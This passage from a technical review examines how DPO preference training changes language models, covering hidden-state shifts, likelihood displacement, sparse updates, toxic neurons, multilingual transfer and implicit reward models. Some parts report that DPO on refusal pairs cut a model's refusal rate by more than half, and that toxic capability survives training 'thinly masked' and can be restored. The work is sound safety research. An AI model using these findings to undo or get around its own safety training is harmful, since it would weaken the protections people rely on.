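shift on new prompt ≈ step size × J(new) × J(trained)ᵀ × push

where J is the table of how strongly each number in the final hidden state responds to each weight when the model reads a given text. The product of the two tables depends on both texts. It tends to be large when the model processes them in similar ways, and it can also turn the push in a new direction. If the model already represents burglary and poisoning alike, a step on a burglary request may carry over to a poisoning request while hardly affecting a cake recipe. Existing concepts can shape the result of DPO in this way, even though the loss mentions only token probabilities.

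### The Llama-2-7B tests

The shifts might still be nearly the same across prompts in practice. To test this, Raina and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on two public preference datasets, OASST1 and Anthropic HH. They recorded the final-layer hidden state for each held-out prompt before and after training, and averaged the differences. They then compared each prompt's shift with this average using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most values were between 0.92 and 0.96.

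They also collected the shifts in a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how much of the movement lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The second-largest value was typically less than a tenth of the largest. This is largely the same finding as before, since nearly parallel vectors have one dominant direction.

A cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 still leaves between 8% and 15% of a shift's squared length outside the shared direction, so part of the shift could be specific to the prompt. Cosine similarity also ignores the shift's length. Raina and colleagues summarise their result as a shift of α(x) times one common vector, where the multiplier α(x) can vary with the prompt x. Most of the dispute is about what α(x) depends on. In the burglary example from the previous section, the shifts would be perfectly parallel in both models, but α would be large in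 model A whenever the prompt contained "break into" and in model B whenever its harm feature was active.

Much of the common direction may have little to do with preferences between good and bad answers. The shift was measured from the pretrained model to the DPO model, with no SFT model in between, so it includes the changes that turn a pretrained model into a chatbot, such as learning to answer a question instead of repeating it. The hidden states came from prompts, and the state at the end of a prompt determines how the answer opens. Chatbots use a few stock openings for many different requests, which by itself would make the shifts similar. To isolate the effect of preferences, researchers would have to compare these shifts with those from a model trained on the same pairs with scrambled labels.

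Raina and colleagues then tried to imitate and undo the training. Adding a preference vector to the pretrained model's hidden states improved its alignment scores and reduced toxicity, but only up to a point. Beyond that, the answers drifted from the original intent. Subtracting the average shift from the DPO model's hidden states made it behave almost like the pretrained model.

The first result is decent evidence that a shared direction can produce some of the effect. The second was almost guaranteed, because the final hidden state contains everything that determines the next token. Subtracting the difference between two models' final states from the second model's state therefore recovers the first model's output, even if DPO rebuilt every earlier layer. The researchers also froze the token embeddings during training, which limits what the tests can show about the model's vocabulary. The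 finding that DPO left the embeddings unchanged was therefore guaranteed too.

Some of the evidence that Raina and colleagues cite even counts against their argument. They describe earlier work by Jain and colleagues, in which safety training left harmless inputs almost unchanged but sharply redirected unsafe ones. A fixed vector added to every prompt can't produce that difference, so something in the model has to distinguish the two kinds of request. A concept of harm learned in pretraining is an obvious candidate.

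### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The idea that DPO pushes a model towards the preferred words is only partly right. The loss depends on the difference between the changes in the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities, so it can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely. In the earlier example with β at 0.1, if the chosen answer's log-probability goes from −40 to −43 and the rejected answer's from −42 to −52, the margin is again 0.1 × (−3 + 10) = 0.7, but the chosen answer is only a twentieth as likely as before. Other answers must have gained the probability that these two lost, and the loss on this pair doesn't determine which ones.

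Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). In their simplest experiment, a model had to say in one token whether it agreed with a statement. They fine-tuned it on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this with ten prompts. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" reduced "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and raised "Maybe", "No" and "Never". In some cases the drop was harmless. When they trained the same model to prefer "Yes" to "No", "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" took its place.

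The vector from the *D-STEER* derivation explains how this can happen. Razin and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of training on one pair of single tokens, every other token's log-probability changes in proportion to the dot product of its word vector with w_chosen − w_rejected, plus a term that is the same for all of them. Consider a toy model whose vectors have only two numbers:

- "No" is (1, 0.5)
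- "Never" is (1, −0.5)
- "Yes" is (−1, 1)

The first number separates denial from agreement. With a hidden state of (2, 2), the logits for "No", "Never" and "Yes" are 3, 1 and 0, and their probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%. The difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never" is (0, 1), because their first numbers are equal. Training pushes the hidden state along that difference, say to (2, 8), which changes the logits to 6, −2 and 6. The gap between "No" and "Never" has grown from 2 to 8, which lowers the loss, but "No" and "Yes" now each have a probability of 50%.

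In the work on DPO's loss, the best evidence for the word-level view is probably that training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" made "Yes" more likely. This would not have happened if the model had learned that the right answer was a denial. But the model was trained on a single prompt with one-word answers, and a preference for "No" over "Never" contains almost no information about whether to agree. A model could only learn a general rule from the pattern across many pairs.

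With longer answers, the hidden states also matter. Razin and colleagues derived a score for how similar the model's representations of two answers are:

score = (sum of chosen answer's hidden states) · (sum of rejected answer's hidden states) − squared length of the first sum

They sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, by this score, and trained models on groups of 512 pairs with low, medium and high scores. In every model, the change in the chosen answers' log-probability followed the exact order of the scores, from a rise in the groups with the lowest scores to the largest fall in those with the highest. Edit distance, which measures how much of one text must change to produce the other, didn't predict the falls. So the effect of DPO on an answer depended more on how the model represented the answer in context than on how much its text overlapped with the other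 one. A purely word-level account has trouble explaining that. However, pairs with high scores often had longer rejected answers, which complicates the interpretation.

Displacement can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each prompt in a set of unsafe prompts, then trained it with DPO to prefer refusals. Its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the model was often learning to prefer one refusal to another. Refusals fell by a similar amount on unsafe prompts outside the training set. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. The failure therefore came mostly from the choice of pairs, and it doesn't show that DPO can't teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

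### Shared tokens and sparse updates

DPO can leave most of a model's weights almost unchanged, which might suggest that the model has learned little. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after different stages of training. DPO left 81.4% of the weights effectively unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 and 95.2% in the 70-billion-parameter version. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged in the models they examined. When they reran DPO and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got almost the same model.

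Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, offer an explanation based on the tokens that the two answers share. The training signal for a pair is

β × (gradient of chosen answer's log-probability − gradient of rejected answer's log-probability)

If the preferred and rejected answers both begin with "Thanks for asking. The capital of Australia is", each token in that opening has the same context in both, so its gradient is added once and subtracted once, and cancels exactly. Only the tokens from the first difference onwards contribute. A word that occurs in both answers after that point cancels only in part, because it follows different text. SFT has no rejected answer to subtract, so every token in its target answer contributes to the gradient.

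Sasaki and Sato measured a representative gradient for each of five models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Under DPO, 90.9% to 94.8% of its entries were close to zero, compared with 3.9% to 19.7% under SFT. They note that the cancellation disappears when two answers have no tokens in common, but they do not establish how much overlap it requires. They also observed likelihood displacement when training GPT-2 Medium for 1,000 passes through 100 pairs. The model's average log-probability fell from −247 to −308 for the chosen answers and from −259 to −437 for the rejected ones.

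Cancellation removes only what the two answers have in common, so a sparse gradient is compatible with learning either facts or style. If one answer gives the capital of Australia as Canberra and the other as Sydney, the factual difference remains. If they differ only in an exclamation mark, the remaining difference is stylistic.

Shared tokens are also probably not the main reason that so few weights change. Mukherjee and colleagues found that DPO changed more than 90% of the weights when the training answers were unlike what the model would write itself, while SFT on model-written answers left about 90% of them unchanged. They conclude that the most important factor is how close the training data are to the model's own output.

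Much of the apparent sparsity comes from rounding. Most developers store or run models in bfloat16, a number format with only eight significant binary digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, calculate that an update must be larger than about 1/256 of a weight to change the stored value. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008, while a typical step in reinforcement learning is around 0.000003. In their experiments, about 99% of the stored values stayed the same at each step, even though about 99% of weights received a nonzero gradient.

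These figures are consistent with Sasaki and Sato's, because a gradient can be nonzero and still very small. But the usual optimizer, Adam, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so even a weight with tiny gradients can take a step of normal size. Whether that step changes the stored model depends on rounding.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their reinforcement learning runs in a more precise 32-bit format. The models performed identically, but the updates were no longer sparse. Training methods do still differ in bfloat16. *The Path Not Taken* (2025), which allowed for the format's uneven spacing, found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and typically 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. But if the same performance can come with sparse or dense updates, the number of changed weights is a poor measure of how much a model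 has learned. DPO's updates aren't sparse in the 32-bit format either. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, kept his models' weights in that format, and at most about 1 in 100,000 stayed the same in any run, including those with DPO.

### Low-rank updates and shallow learning

A similar argument concerns rank, the number of independent directions in the change to a weight matrix. The DPO updates that Mukherjee and colleagues measured had 99.8% of the maximum possible rank, while *D-STEER* describes DPO's effect as almost rank one. These findings are compatible because the first is about the changes to the weights and the second is about the resulting shifts in hidden states on a set of prompts.

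The number of directions in an update also depends on how they are counted. Suppose an update has one direction of strength 10 and a hundred of strength 1. Its rank is 101, but its stable rank, the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength, is 200 ÷ 100 = 2. Altaf found this pattern of a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones in every update he examined, so almost any fine-tuning update can look broad by one measure and narrow by another.

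As a control for tests of DPO's geometry, Altaf also trained a small Qwen model with DPO on 10,000 pairs, then again on the same pairs after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random half of them. The first model preferred the chosen answer in 65% of held-out pairs, while the second was at chance, with 51%. Yet their updates were almost equally concentrated, with stable ranks of 0.053 and 0.055 of the maximum, compared with 0.436 for random noise. The most concentrated update came from ordinary training on Wikipedia text with scrambled word order. A concentrated update therefore doesn't show that a model has learned a preference, let alone how general the preference is.

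The direction of the update was more informative. The updates from two runs on real preferences had a cosine similarity of 0.084, while those from a real run and the swapped run had 0.040, even though both used the same pairs. Altaf cautions that this result comes from one swapped run on one model.

Other researchers had argued that post-training is superficial because it barely changes a related measure, the effective rank of the complete weight matrices. Altaf added random noise of the same size as the real update to a pretrained Qwen model. The effective rank changed by only 0.5%, but accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 59.5% to about 4%. Effective rank therefore can't be used to determine whether what a model learns in post-training is deep or superficial.

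There is a more basic reason why low rank doesn't imply shallowness. A rank-one update to a weight matrix changes its output by

change = u × (a · h)

where h is the incoming hidden state and a and u are fixed vectors. The update checks how strongly h points along a, then adds that amount of u. If a picks out the model's existing feature for harm and u makes a refusal more likely, this one direction implements "refuse when the request is harmful" on every topic the feature covers. If a picks out the phrase "break into", the model has learned a trigger phrase. Both updates have a rank of one. A full-rank update, meanwhile, could consist of thousands of separate trigger phrases.

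In *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested what the strong and weak directions do. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a low-rank addition to them, here with at most 64 directions per matrix. After training, they split each addition into its 16 strongest directions (the head) and the rest (the tail). Loading only the head into the base model produced most of the visible change in behaviour, while loading only the tail had little effect. When they combined the head from one training run with the tail from another, the resulting model behaved more like the model from the run that supplied the head.

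They got a different result when they restricted the training itself. A model that could only use the 16 strongest directions at each step learned something, but did much worse than one trained without this limit, especially on tasks unlike the training data. So the directions that dominate a finished model's behaviour were not enough for it to learn to generalise. The difference between the two results may not carry over to honesty or harmlessness, because the tasks were problems with checkable answers, or to full fine-tuning, because LoRA had already limited the rank.

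In another experiment, they kept the prompts but gave each one the preference pair from a different prompt. Performance fell sharply, even though the same preferred answers were still in the data. If DPO only raised the probability of certain words everywhere, the shuffled pairs would have worked about as well as the original ones. The models must have learned a relation between prompts and answers, though that relation could still be a set of narrow associations.

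### Which layers matter

Shallow learning might also mean learning confined to the last few layers, and the findings on this conflict. Raina and colleagues place DPO's effect in layers 22 to 30 of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers. Mukherjee and colleagues found that DPO changed a similar share of weights in nearly every layer of Tulu 3. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that in models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, most of the changes were in the intermediate layers.

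*Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) also points to the middle of the network. Using 80 preference pairs from Anthropic, Chaudhury transplanted hidden states between the base and Instruct versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one layer at a time, and measured how much this raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The effect was largest around the middle of the 16 layers. In one of these layers, transplanting only four main directions gave about the same average gain as the full transplant (161.6 compared with 160.3).

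To find the most important layer, Chaudhury used LASSO, a form of regression that sets the weights of weaker predictors to zero. Only layer 8 kept a nonzero weight. This doesn't show that layer 8 is the only layer that matters, because neighbouring layers tend to be correlated, and LASSO often keeps one of several correlated predictors and drops the rest. Layer 8's weight was negative (−0.18), so larger shifts at that layer went with smaller gains.

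The weak effect of the late layers is also puzzling, because the output depends only on the last hidden state, so transplanting that state at every position should carry over nearly all of the Instruct model's preferences. The mid-layer transplants may have put the base model into an unnatural state that exaggerated their effect. The study also tested only one pair of models, and Instruct models go through SFT as well as preference training, so it can't show whether DPO caused the mid-layer effect.

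Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. A changed weight in layer 3 alters the hidden states in every later layer, so differences between two models can build up towards the output even when training has changed all layers equally. The large shifts that Raina and colleagues saw near the top could have come from changes made there or from earlier changes carried forward. Distinguishing the two requires tracing one behaviour from the changed weights to the output, as Lee and colleagues did with toxic language in GPT-2.

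## How DPO makes a model less toxic

Lee and colleagues studied how DPO reduces toxic language in two models, GPT-2 medium and Llama-2-7B. They applied DPO directly to the pretrained models, without supervised fine-tuning first, so any change must come from the preference training. Later work on newer models confirmed part of their explanation but showed that it doesn't account for most of the effect.

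### Toxic neurons in GPT-2

The account centres on neurons in the feed-forward blocks. GPT-2 medium has 24 of these blocks with 4,096 neurons each, or 98,304 in total. Each neuron has two vectors, a key and a value. The block takes the dot product of the key with the incoming hidden state and passes the result through an activation function, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into values near zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which sets how much of its value vector the block adds to the hidden state:

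block output = activation 1 × value 1 + activation 2 × value 2 + …

A value vector raises the logits of some words and lowers those of others. Suppose its dot product with the unembedding column for a swear word is 2, and the neuron's activation is 1.5. Ignoring later layers, the neuron then adds 3 to the word's logit, which multiplies the word's probability by about 20 relative to words the neuron doesn't affect.

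To find neurons that promote toxic words, Lee and colleagues picked the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the toxicity probe described earlier. Many promote a recognisable group of words. The closest match, in layer 19, promotes swear words along with "garbage" and "trash". Others promote "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", or "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward", and one promotes sexual vocabulary.

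The researchers then tested whether these directions affect what the model writes. They had GPT-2 continue 1,199 text openings from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset, chosen because they tend to draw out extremely toxic continuations. An automated classifier gave GPT-2's continuations a toxicity score of 0.453 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell to 0.245 when the researchers subtracted a multiple of the probe's direction from the last hidden state, and to 0.305 when they instead subtracted a multiple of the layer-19 neuron's value vector. GPT-2 therefore had a direction that could control toxic output before any preference training.

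### How DPO bypasses them

Lee and colleagues generated 24,576 preference pairs from Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 produced the preferred continuations by always picking the most probable next token. They generated the rejected continuations with PPLM, a technique that pushes a model's activations towards a chosen attribute as it writes, using the toxicity probe to define that attribute. They stopped training after about 6,700 pairs, when the loss on held-out pairs had levelled off.

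After DPO, GPT-2's toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 21.7 to 23.3. Its most probable next word after "Holy" changed from a swear word to "cow", and it continued "You are such a piece of" with "work". In the three such examples that Lee and colleagues print, the swear word dropped from first place only to third or fourth.

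DPO hardly changed the weights. Every parameter had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, including the keys and values of the toxic neurons. But DPO did change how strongly those neurons activated. In a toy example with two-number vectors, suppose a toxic neuron has the key (2, −1) and the hidden state is (3, 2). The dot product is 4, so the neuron is strongly active. If small changes in earlier layers shift the hidden state by (−1.5, 1), to (1.5, 3), the dot product becomes 0 and the neuron adds nothing, even though its own weights haven't changed.

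Lee and colleagues call this shift an offset. At layer 19 it was similar across prompts, which fits the claim from the previous section that DPO adds nearly the same vector everywhere. They traced the offset to the value vectors of earlier neurons, most of which had moved in the opposite direction. These changes can still produce the offset because the activation function gives inactive neurons a slightly negative activation instead of zero, which reverses the direction of the change. If a neuron's activation is −0.1 and training changes its value vector by −0.02 along the offset, the neuron contributes +0.002. Nearly 78,000 neurons come before the feed-forward block in layer 19, so contributions of this size can add up.

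On this reading, DPO leaves the capacity for toxic language in place but bypasses it. Lee and colleagues support this reading by restoring toxic behaviour in both trained models, fully in GPT-2 and partly in Llama 2. They suspect that the KL penalty explains why DPO's changes are so small and widely distributed.

In Llama 2, DPO reduced toxicity from 0.359 to 0.138 and again left the toxic value vectors as they were, but the researchers didn't see the same pattern of changes in earlier value vectors. Llama 2's feed-forward blocks compute each activation as the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate. After DPO, both numbers were lower for the toxic neurons, so these neurons were largely switched off. DPO bypassed the toxic value vectors in both models, but the details depended on the architecture.

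### How much the toxic neurons matter

A fall in the toxic neurons' activations doesn't show how much of the drop in toxicity it caused. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2025) measured that share with activation patching in GPT-2 medium, Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained a copy of each pretrained model with DPO on the same kind of Wikipedia-based pairs, then recorded each neuron's average activation in the DPO copy over the 1,199 test prompts and 20 generated tokens per prompt.

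They took the pretrained model, set its toxic neurons to these averages and left everything else alone. Patching the 256 neurons most aligned with the probe produced 24% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. If DPO worked mainly by quietening toxic neurons, these figures should have been close to 100%. The team also tried a stricter definition, which counted a neuron as toxic only if a toxic word was among the ten nearest to its value vector. By that definition, the share was about 20% in GPT-2 and less than 2% in the other models, where only 3 to 14 neurons qualified.

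Earlier versions of the work, on GPT-2 alone, gave different figures. In its abstract, the workshop paper *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* attributes 31.8% of the reduction to deactivated toxic neurons. In *Beyond Toxic Neurons* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), patching 128 toxic neurons gave about 20% of DPO's effect. When the same paper added up each neuron's direct contribution along the probe's direction, dampened toxic neurons accounted for only 4.9% of the reduction. The share depends on how researchers choose the neurons and measure their effect, but every estimate is below a third.

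This is consistent with the steering result, in which subtracting a single neuron's value vector achieved about 60% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. Steering subtracted a scaled-up version of that vector from the final hidden state, which reduces the toxic direction whichever neurons put it there. Switching off all 128 toxic neurons in GPT-2 only lowered its toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.409. So the direction matters a great deal, but most of the activity along it comes from neurons outside those 128.

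### Four groups of neurons

To find out where the rest of the effect comes from, Yang and colleagues calculated how much every feed-forward neuron contributes to the probe's toxicity direction. A neuron's contribution is its activation multiplied by its alignment, the dot product of its value vector with that direction. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of the neurons in each model contributed less toxicity than before, and the rest contributed more.

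The neurons that contributed less to toxicity after DPO fall into four groups, depending on whether their alignment with toxicity and their original activation are positive or negative. A neuron aligned with toxicity contributes less when its activation falls, either from positive towards zero or from negative to more negative. A neuron that points away from toxicity contributes less when its activation rises. If its activation was positive, the rise adds more of an anti-toxic vector. If its activation was negative, the neuron had been adding the reverse of an anti-toxic vector, which is toxic, and an activation closer to zero adds less of it.

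The following toy model has one neuron from each group and two that work against the reduction.

| Neuron | Alignment with toxicity | Activation before → after | Contribution before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic-aligned, positive activation | 1.0 | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.20 → 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Toxic-aligned, negative activation | 0.5 | −0.08 → −0.16 | −0.04 → −0.08 | −0.04 |
| Anti-toxic, positive activation | −0.3 | 0.20 → 0.30 | −0.06 → −0.09 | −0.03 |
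| Anti-toxic, negative activation | −0.5 | −0.16 → −0.04 | 0.08 → 0.02 | −0.06 |
| Opposing, toxic-aligned | 0.4 | 0.10 → 0.20 | 0.04 → 0.08 | +0.04 |
| Opposing, anti-toxic | −0.2 | 0.30 → 0.10 | −0.06 → −0.02 | +0.04 |
| Total | | | 0.16 → 0.10 | −0.06 |

The four helpful neurons remove 0.14 and the two opposing ones add back 0.08, for a net reduction of 0.06. Patching only the most toxic-aligned neuron, in the top row, would lower the total from 0.16 to 0.15, a sixth of the net reduction. Patching all four helpful neurons would lower it to 0.02, less than in the fully trained model, because the patch leaves out the two opposing neurons.

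The real models behaved similarly. Yang and colleagues used a different toxicity classifier from Lee and colleagues, so GPT-2's scores differ from those above.

| Model | Pretrained | 256 toxic neurons patched | All four groups patched | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
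| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |

Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and achieved 85% of DPO's reduction in Llama and 94% in Gemma. Patching only the opposing neurons made all four pretrained models more toxic. So DPO's change is spread over a very large number of neurons, and their contributions along the probe's direction affect the output.

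The four groups, however, follow from the rules for multiplying positive and negative numbers. Since DPO barely changes the value vectors, any neuron whose contribution falls must belong to one of them. The researchers also selected the neurons because their contributions fell. They found no correlation between how much a neuron's activation shifted and how closely it aligned with the probe, and they describe the shifts as "largely random". Random shifts would also lower the contributions of about half the neurons, and patching in only that half would probably make a model less toxic too. Running the same test with random shifts of equal size would show how much of the result is due to DPO and how much to the selection.

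The patching also set each neuron to the same average activation on every prompt, so a fixed set of changes is enough to make text less toxic on prompts chosen for their toxicity. Like the shared shift in the previous section, this result does not show whether DPO's own changes depend on the prompt.

### Whether the capacity for toxic language remains

Yang and colleagues still agree with Lee and colleagues on the main point. They conclude that DPO leaves harmful capabilities "merely thinly masked". They also conclude that a small disturbance almost anywhere in the network might expose these capabilities, because the output's safety doesn't depend on a few neurons that developers could protect.

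*IF-GUIDE* (2025), which proposes a different way to detoxify models, supports this. It examined which words the middle layers of Pythia-1B would predict if the computation stopped there. In both the pretrained model and the DPO model, toxic words began to gain probability at around layer 10 and then rose sharply, so DPO had apparently left the early stages of toxic output intact. In the model trained with the new method, the average probability of toxic words never exceeded 0.004 in any layer.

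Some evidence points the other way. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) fine-tuned the pretrained Gemma-3-1B with DPO on pairs of its own answers. In the ordinary version, a text classifier picked the less toxic answer in each pair. The share of toxic answers fell from 23% to 11%, and toxicity became harder to detect from the hidden states. They measured detectability by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen toxic answer above a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is chance level). Probes trained on the original model had an AUC of 0.866 on the DPO model, and new probes trained on the DPO model reached only 0.770.

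When a probe rather than the text classifier chose the preferred answers, fresh probes reached 0.926, and when an ensemble of ten probes chose them, fresh probes reached 0.992. These models produced only slightly more toxic text than the ordinary DPO model (14% and 15%), so a shortage of toxic answers to learn from is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But the results come from a single run, and Wehner and Fritz warn that they are noisy.

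If the difference is real, it affects how to interpret the GPT-2 study, because Lee and colleagues also built their preference pairs by using a probe to steer the rejected answers towards toxicity. The toxicity direction may have changed so little during DPO partly because it had shaped the training data. Ordinary preference data, in which people or a separate model judge the text, might change the model's representations more.

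### Harm or swear words

Of the three views, the reuse of existing concepts fits these experiments best. The toxicity direction existed before training, steering the pretrained model along it imitated much of DPO's effect, and no experiment found a part of the trained model that did something the pretrained model couldn't. However, the way the researchers made the pairs favoured this outcome, because the training signal pushed GPT-2 away from the same direction that they later used to measure the change.

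The results count against the simplest word-level account, in which DPO lowers the scores of swear words at the output. This account was plausible because GPT-2's unembedding matrix moved somewhat more than its other weights, but the patched models became less toxic even with their original unembedding matrices. The effect also transferred from Wikipedia sentences in training to provocative openings in the tests, so the model had learned more than what to write in one kind of context. This is only modest evidence of generality, because a swear word is the same token in both settings, and a model that had become less likely to use swear words everywhere would also pass this test.

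It is also unclear what the toxicity direction represents. In GPT-2, Gemma and Mistral, the words nearest to the probe are mostly swear words, and in Llama they are a mix of swear words and apparently unrelated fragments. The probe may therefore track vocabulary more than harm. Some neurons suggest something broader, since they are associated with words like "hypocritical" and "coward", which are insults but not swear words. When Yang and colleagues split GPT-2's toxic value vectors into three main directions, one corresponded to strong swear words, another to milder insults and the third to sexual terms. About three quarters of the neurons aligned with at least one of these directions and against another, so "toxic-aligned" has no single meaning even within one small model.

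Another experiment by Yang and colleagues further supports the vocabulary reading. They replaced the probe with a direction made from ten words, subtracting the average embedding of "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome" from the average embedding of five swear words. Then, without any training, they adjusted the activations of 60% of the neurons by 1% each, lowering those aligned with the direction and raising those opposed to it. The toxicity scores were 0.238 for GPT-2, 0.258 for Llama, 0.216 for Gemma and 0.162 for Mistral, all close to DPO's or better. The edited models did somewhat worse than the DPO models at continuing Wikipedia sentences.

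A direction built from ten words can thus reduce toxicity about as much as preference training does, at least as measured by an automated classifier. But the embedding of an insult also carries some of its meaning, so the direction might represent contempt as well as particular words. The classifier's scores may also depend heavily on swear words. To test whether training teaches models to avoid harm or only certain words, researchers could test the trained models on polite threats and on swearing between friends. A model that avoids harm should become less likely to write the threats, while one that avoids certain words should mainly swear less.

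All of this evidence can be explained without assuming that DPO taught the model a new general rule. But it doesn't rule out that other kinds of preference training teach such rules, because pairs that differ mainly in toxicity train a model to do little more than avoid toxicity.

### Transfer to other languages

Switching languages changes the vocabulary while keeping the meaning. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) used the same 24,576 English pairs to train multilingual models, then tested them on about 1,000 toxic prompts in each of 17 languages, including Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Russian. The researchers sampled 25 continuations for each prompt. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, averaged over all the languages, fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT (1.3 billion parameters), from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama-3-8B,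 and from 56.8% to 23.2% for Aya-23 (8 billion parameters). The researchers trained only a small set of added weights in the two larger models, less than 2% of the total, and think this is why those models improved less.

They also looked inside the model for the cause and found that some toxic neurons had value vectors that promoted toxic words in several languages. The same neurons responded to toxic prompts in different languages, and English-only DPO lowered their activations. Yang and colleagues' patching results suggest that such neurons are probably only part of the explanation, but the neurons do show that the pretrained model already linked toxic words across languages.

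A change confined to English words can't explain these results, since most Korean or Arabic swear words are different tokens. But the model may have learned something other than avoiding harm. After DPO, several of the continuations that Li and colleagues print read like news reports, with phrases such as "according to the release". The preferred answers in training were ordinary continuations of encyclopedia text, and a general shift towards that style would also reduce toxicity in every language. That would still be a broader change than one to particular words.

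The transfer was uneven, and in mGPT it was weakest for Hindi, Korean and Czech. Transfer correlated strongly with how well a model could match English sentences to their translations, which measures how similarly it represents the two languages. The reuse view predicts this pattern, because reusing an existing concept of toxicity can reduce toxicity only in languages that the concept already covers. Li and colleagues also cite several earlier studies of another safety task, refusing malicious instructions, in which preference training transferred poorly between languages, even to Chinese.

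## Testing reward models with paraphrases and translations

Paraphrases and translations can also test whether a reward model's scores depend on an answer's wording or its meaning. Reward models are convenient for this because they can score any answer, even one a language model would never write. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran this test on two types of reward model that differ only in how they compute the reward.

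### Two formulas for a reward

An explicit reward model's score is the dot product of h, its hidden state at the end of the answer, with a vector of weights u that it learns in training:

explicit reward = u · h(prompt, answer)

An implicit reward model uses the quantity inside the DPO loss instead:

implicit reward = β × (answer's log-probability under the trained model − its log-probability under the reference model)

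Every DPO run therefore trains an implicit reward model, which some researchers use to score answers. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), for example, describes methods that use it to give feedback on the individual steps of a solution.

Developers can build both types from the same language model and train them on the same preference pairs with the same loss. The usual measure of success is accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher reward, which would be about 50% with random guessing.

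Several earlier studies found implicit models less accurate than explicit ones, especially on data unlike their training data. Newer results look similar. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, the DPO version of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 scored 55.4%, while four explicit models of about the same size scored between 61.9% and 70.0%. But the models also differed in their training data. Razin and colleagues removed that difference by training both types themselves.

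### How one training pair affects other answers

They began by calculating how a small training step on one preference pair changes the reward of some other answer. To make this manageable, they assumed that the hidden states stay fixed, so that training changes only u in the explicit model and the unembedding matrix in the implicit one. For the explicit model, the result is

change in reward = step size × h(new answer) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected))

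The words of an answer affect the reward here only through the hidden states. If the language model represents "Yes" and "Certainly" similarly, raising the reward for "Yes" also raises the reward for "Certainly".

For the implicit model, the change is a sum over all pairings of a position in the new answer with a position in a training answer. Each term is the dot product of the hidden states at the two positions, multiplied by a coefficient:

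coefficient = (1 if the tokens are the same, otherwise 0) − probability of the new answer's token in the training answer's context − probability of the training answer's token in the new answer's context + overlap between the two sets of next-token probabilities

Terms for the chosen answer count positively and terms for the rejected one negatively. When the two tokens are the same, the coefficient is positive, and the implicit model behaves much like the explicit one. The coefficient can be negative when the tokens differ, most likely when each would have been plausible in the other's place, as synonyms often are. Training on a chosen answer can therefore lower the reward of its paraphrase.

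Suppose a model can answer a prompt with one of four tokens, and a preference pair favours "Yes" over "No". In the implicit model, with β = 0.1, a training step adds 1 to the logit of "Yes" and subtracts 1 from the logit of "No". In the explicit model, the hidden state after each answer has two numbers, one for agreement and one for formality, and a training step moves u from (0, 0) to (1, 0).

| Answer | Probability before → after | Change in implicit reward | Hidden state after the answer | Change in explicit reward |
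|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (chosen) | 40% → 72.6% | +0.060 | (1, 0) | +1.0 |
| "No" (rejected) | 30% → 7.4% | −0.140 | (−1, 0) | −1.0 |
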